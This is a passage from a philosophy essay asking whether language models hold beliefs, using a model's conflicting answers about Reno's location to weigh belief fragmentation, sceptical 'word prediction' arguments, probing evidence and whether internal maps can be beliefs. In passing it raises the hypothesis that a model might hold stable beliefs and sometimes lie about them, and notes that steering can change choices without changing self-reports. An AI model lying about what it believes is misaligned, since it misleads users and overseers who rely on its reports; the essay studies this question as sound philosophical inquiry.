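Lewis used his two maps in different places, but the model gives both of its answers in one reply. A closer comparison is Robert Stalnaker's chess player, whom Egan describes as playing expertly while giving his friends sincere but terrible advice. He relies on one body of information when he moves and another when he talks about chess. The model might likewise believe that Reno is to the west for the purpose of writing coordinates and to the east for the purpose of giving directions, in which case neither answer would be a lie. The finding that steering can change models' choices about risk without changing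 their self-reports fits this account well.

With enough fragments, the theory can explain anything, a worry Egan takes from Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo. For example, a flat map of thirty cities needs only 57 numbers to account for 435 distances, so even a separate map for each of two tasks would explain a lot. But a map of three cities needs three numbers to account for three distances, so if a researcher needed a new map for every three cities, the maps would only restate the model's answers.

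If a model's belief about where Reno is is divided, the model should have two maps, each of which predicts its answers to new questions. The map it uses for directions should predict which direction it gives from San Diego to Las Vegas or Boise, and that map should stay the same when the question is reworded. If every rewording required another map, dividing the belief into fragments would not explain the model's answers.

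### The case against beliefs

Sceptics think the Reno case supports their view. Many texts give Reno's longitude, and many others describe Nevada as east of California. A system that had learned only which words tend to follow others could repeat both claims without detecting the conflict. A person who had just written down 117° and 120° west, and understood what they meant, would probably notice it.

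The general argument comes in several versions. Murray Shanahan, whom Herrmann and Levinstein quote, argued that a language model on its own has no real knowledge, because it only predicts sequences. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages two people send through it. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't know what the messages mean, however good its imitations become, because it has never seen anything on land.

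Herrmann and Levinstein reply that Shanahan's argument confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected people for having descendants, and people track the truth partly because it helps with that. Similarly, a model might represent physics because doing so helps it predict the next word of a physics textbook.

Goldstein and Levinstein add evidence from a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read the contents of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, and editing those activations changed the moves it predicted. The model did equally well on games with an opening left out of its training data, so it had not just memorised games. In reply to the octopus argument, they point out that texts about cats exist because of cats, so a model trained on those texts has an indirect causal link to cats. The octopus argument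 also doesn't cover models that take in images.

These replies make a good case that models represent things, but belief requires more. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat to attributing beliefs to models is instability. If a small change in a prompt changes what a model says, it is hard to see a stable belief behind it. They suggest that the model might have stable beliefs and sometimes lie about them. But unstable answers are poor evidence of lying, because a bad question or a bias toward option A can also produce them.

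They also suggest that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. Smolin and Wilder provide some support for this. They had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Beliefs may therefore belong partly to a conversation rather than to the model as a whole. But this doesn't resolve the Reno case, where the conflicting answers come in the same conversation.

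Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have beliefs and desires, but more recent results on stability support the view that models have beliefs more strongly than the evidence they had in 2024. A sceptic should be troubled if learning one new fact led a model to many correct answers that no text contains. For example, a researcher could invent a town, tell the model only its coordinates, and ask for the direction and distance from it to a hundred real cities. Correct answers could hardly come from word associations. The sceptic might still call this calculation rather than belief, but would then have to say what belief requires that the model lacks.

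### Can a map be a belief?

A belief is usually true or false, while a map is more or less accurate. A map that places Reno at 120° west is slightly inaccurate, since the city is at about 119.8°, but few people would call the map false. The claims that follow from the map can be true or false. If it also places San Diego at 117° west, it implies that Reno is farther west, which is true, and that the two cities are at least 3° of longitude apart, which is false (the gap is about 2.6°).

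A map with a margin of error can be true or false as a whole. It allows every layout within the margin, and it is true if the real layout is one of them. Similarly, Egan describes a standard way to represent a person's beliefs as the set of possible worlds the person has not ruled out. With a margin of 1° either way, San Diego lies between 116° and 118° west and Reno between 119° and 121°, so Reno is farther west in every allowed layout. With a margin of 2°, the ranges overlap, and the map no longer implies which city is farther west.

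Two models whose maps have the same centre points could differ in what they believe if the margins around those points differ. A researcher would have to work out the margins from the model, for instance from how much its answers vary or which bets it accepts. The average error of a location probe can't be used instead, because the error may come from the probe.

An accurate internal map isn't enough for belief. A model trained on *The Lord of the Rings* and its appendices might have an excellent map of Middle-earth and still treat the place as fictional. We could tell from how the model used the map, for example whether it included Middle-earth when planning real trips. The map can provide the content of a belief, but the model also has to use it as a guide to the real world.

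Many of the maps that researchers have compared have no clear standard of truth. There is a definite distance between San Diego and Reno, but there is no fact about exactly how related "dog" is to "leash". If a model's forced choices and its activations arrange nouns differently, the model may be sorting words in two ways, as a librarian might sort books by subject for readers and by size for the shelves.
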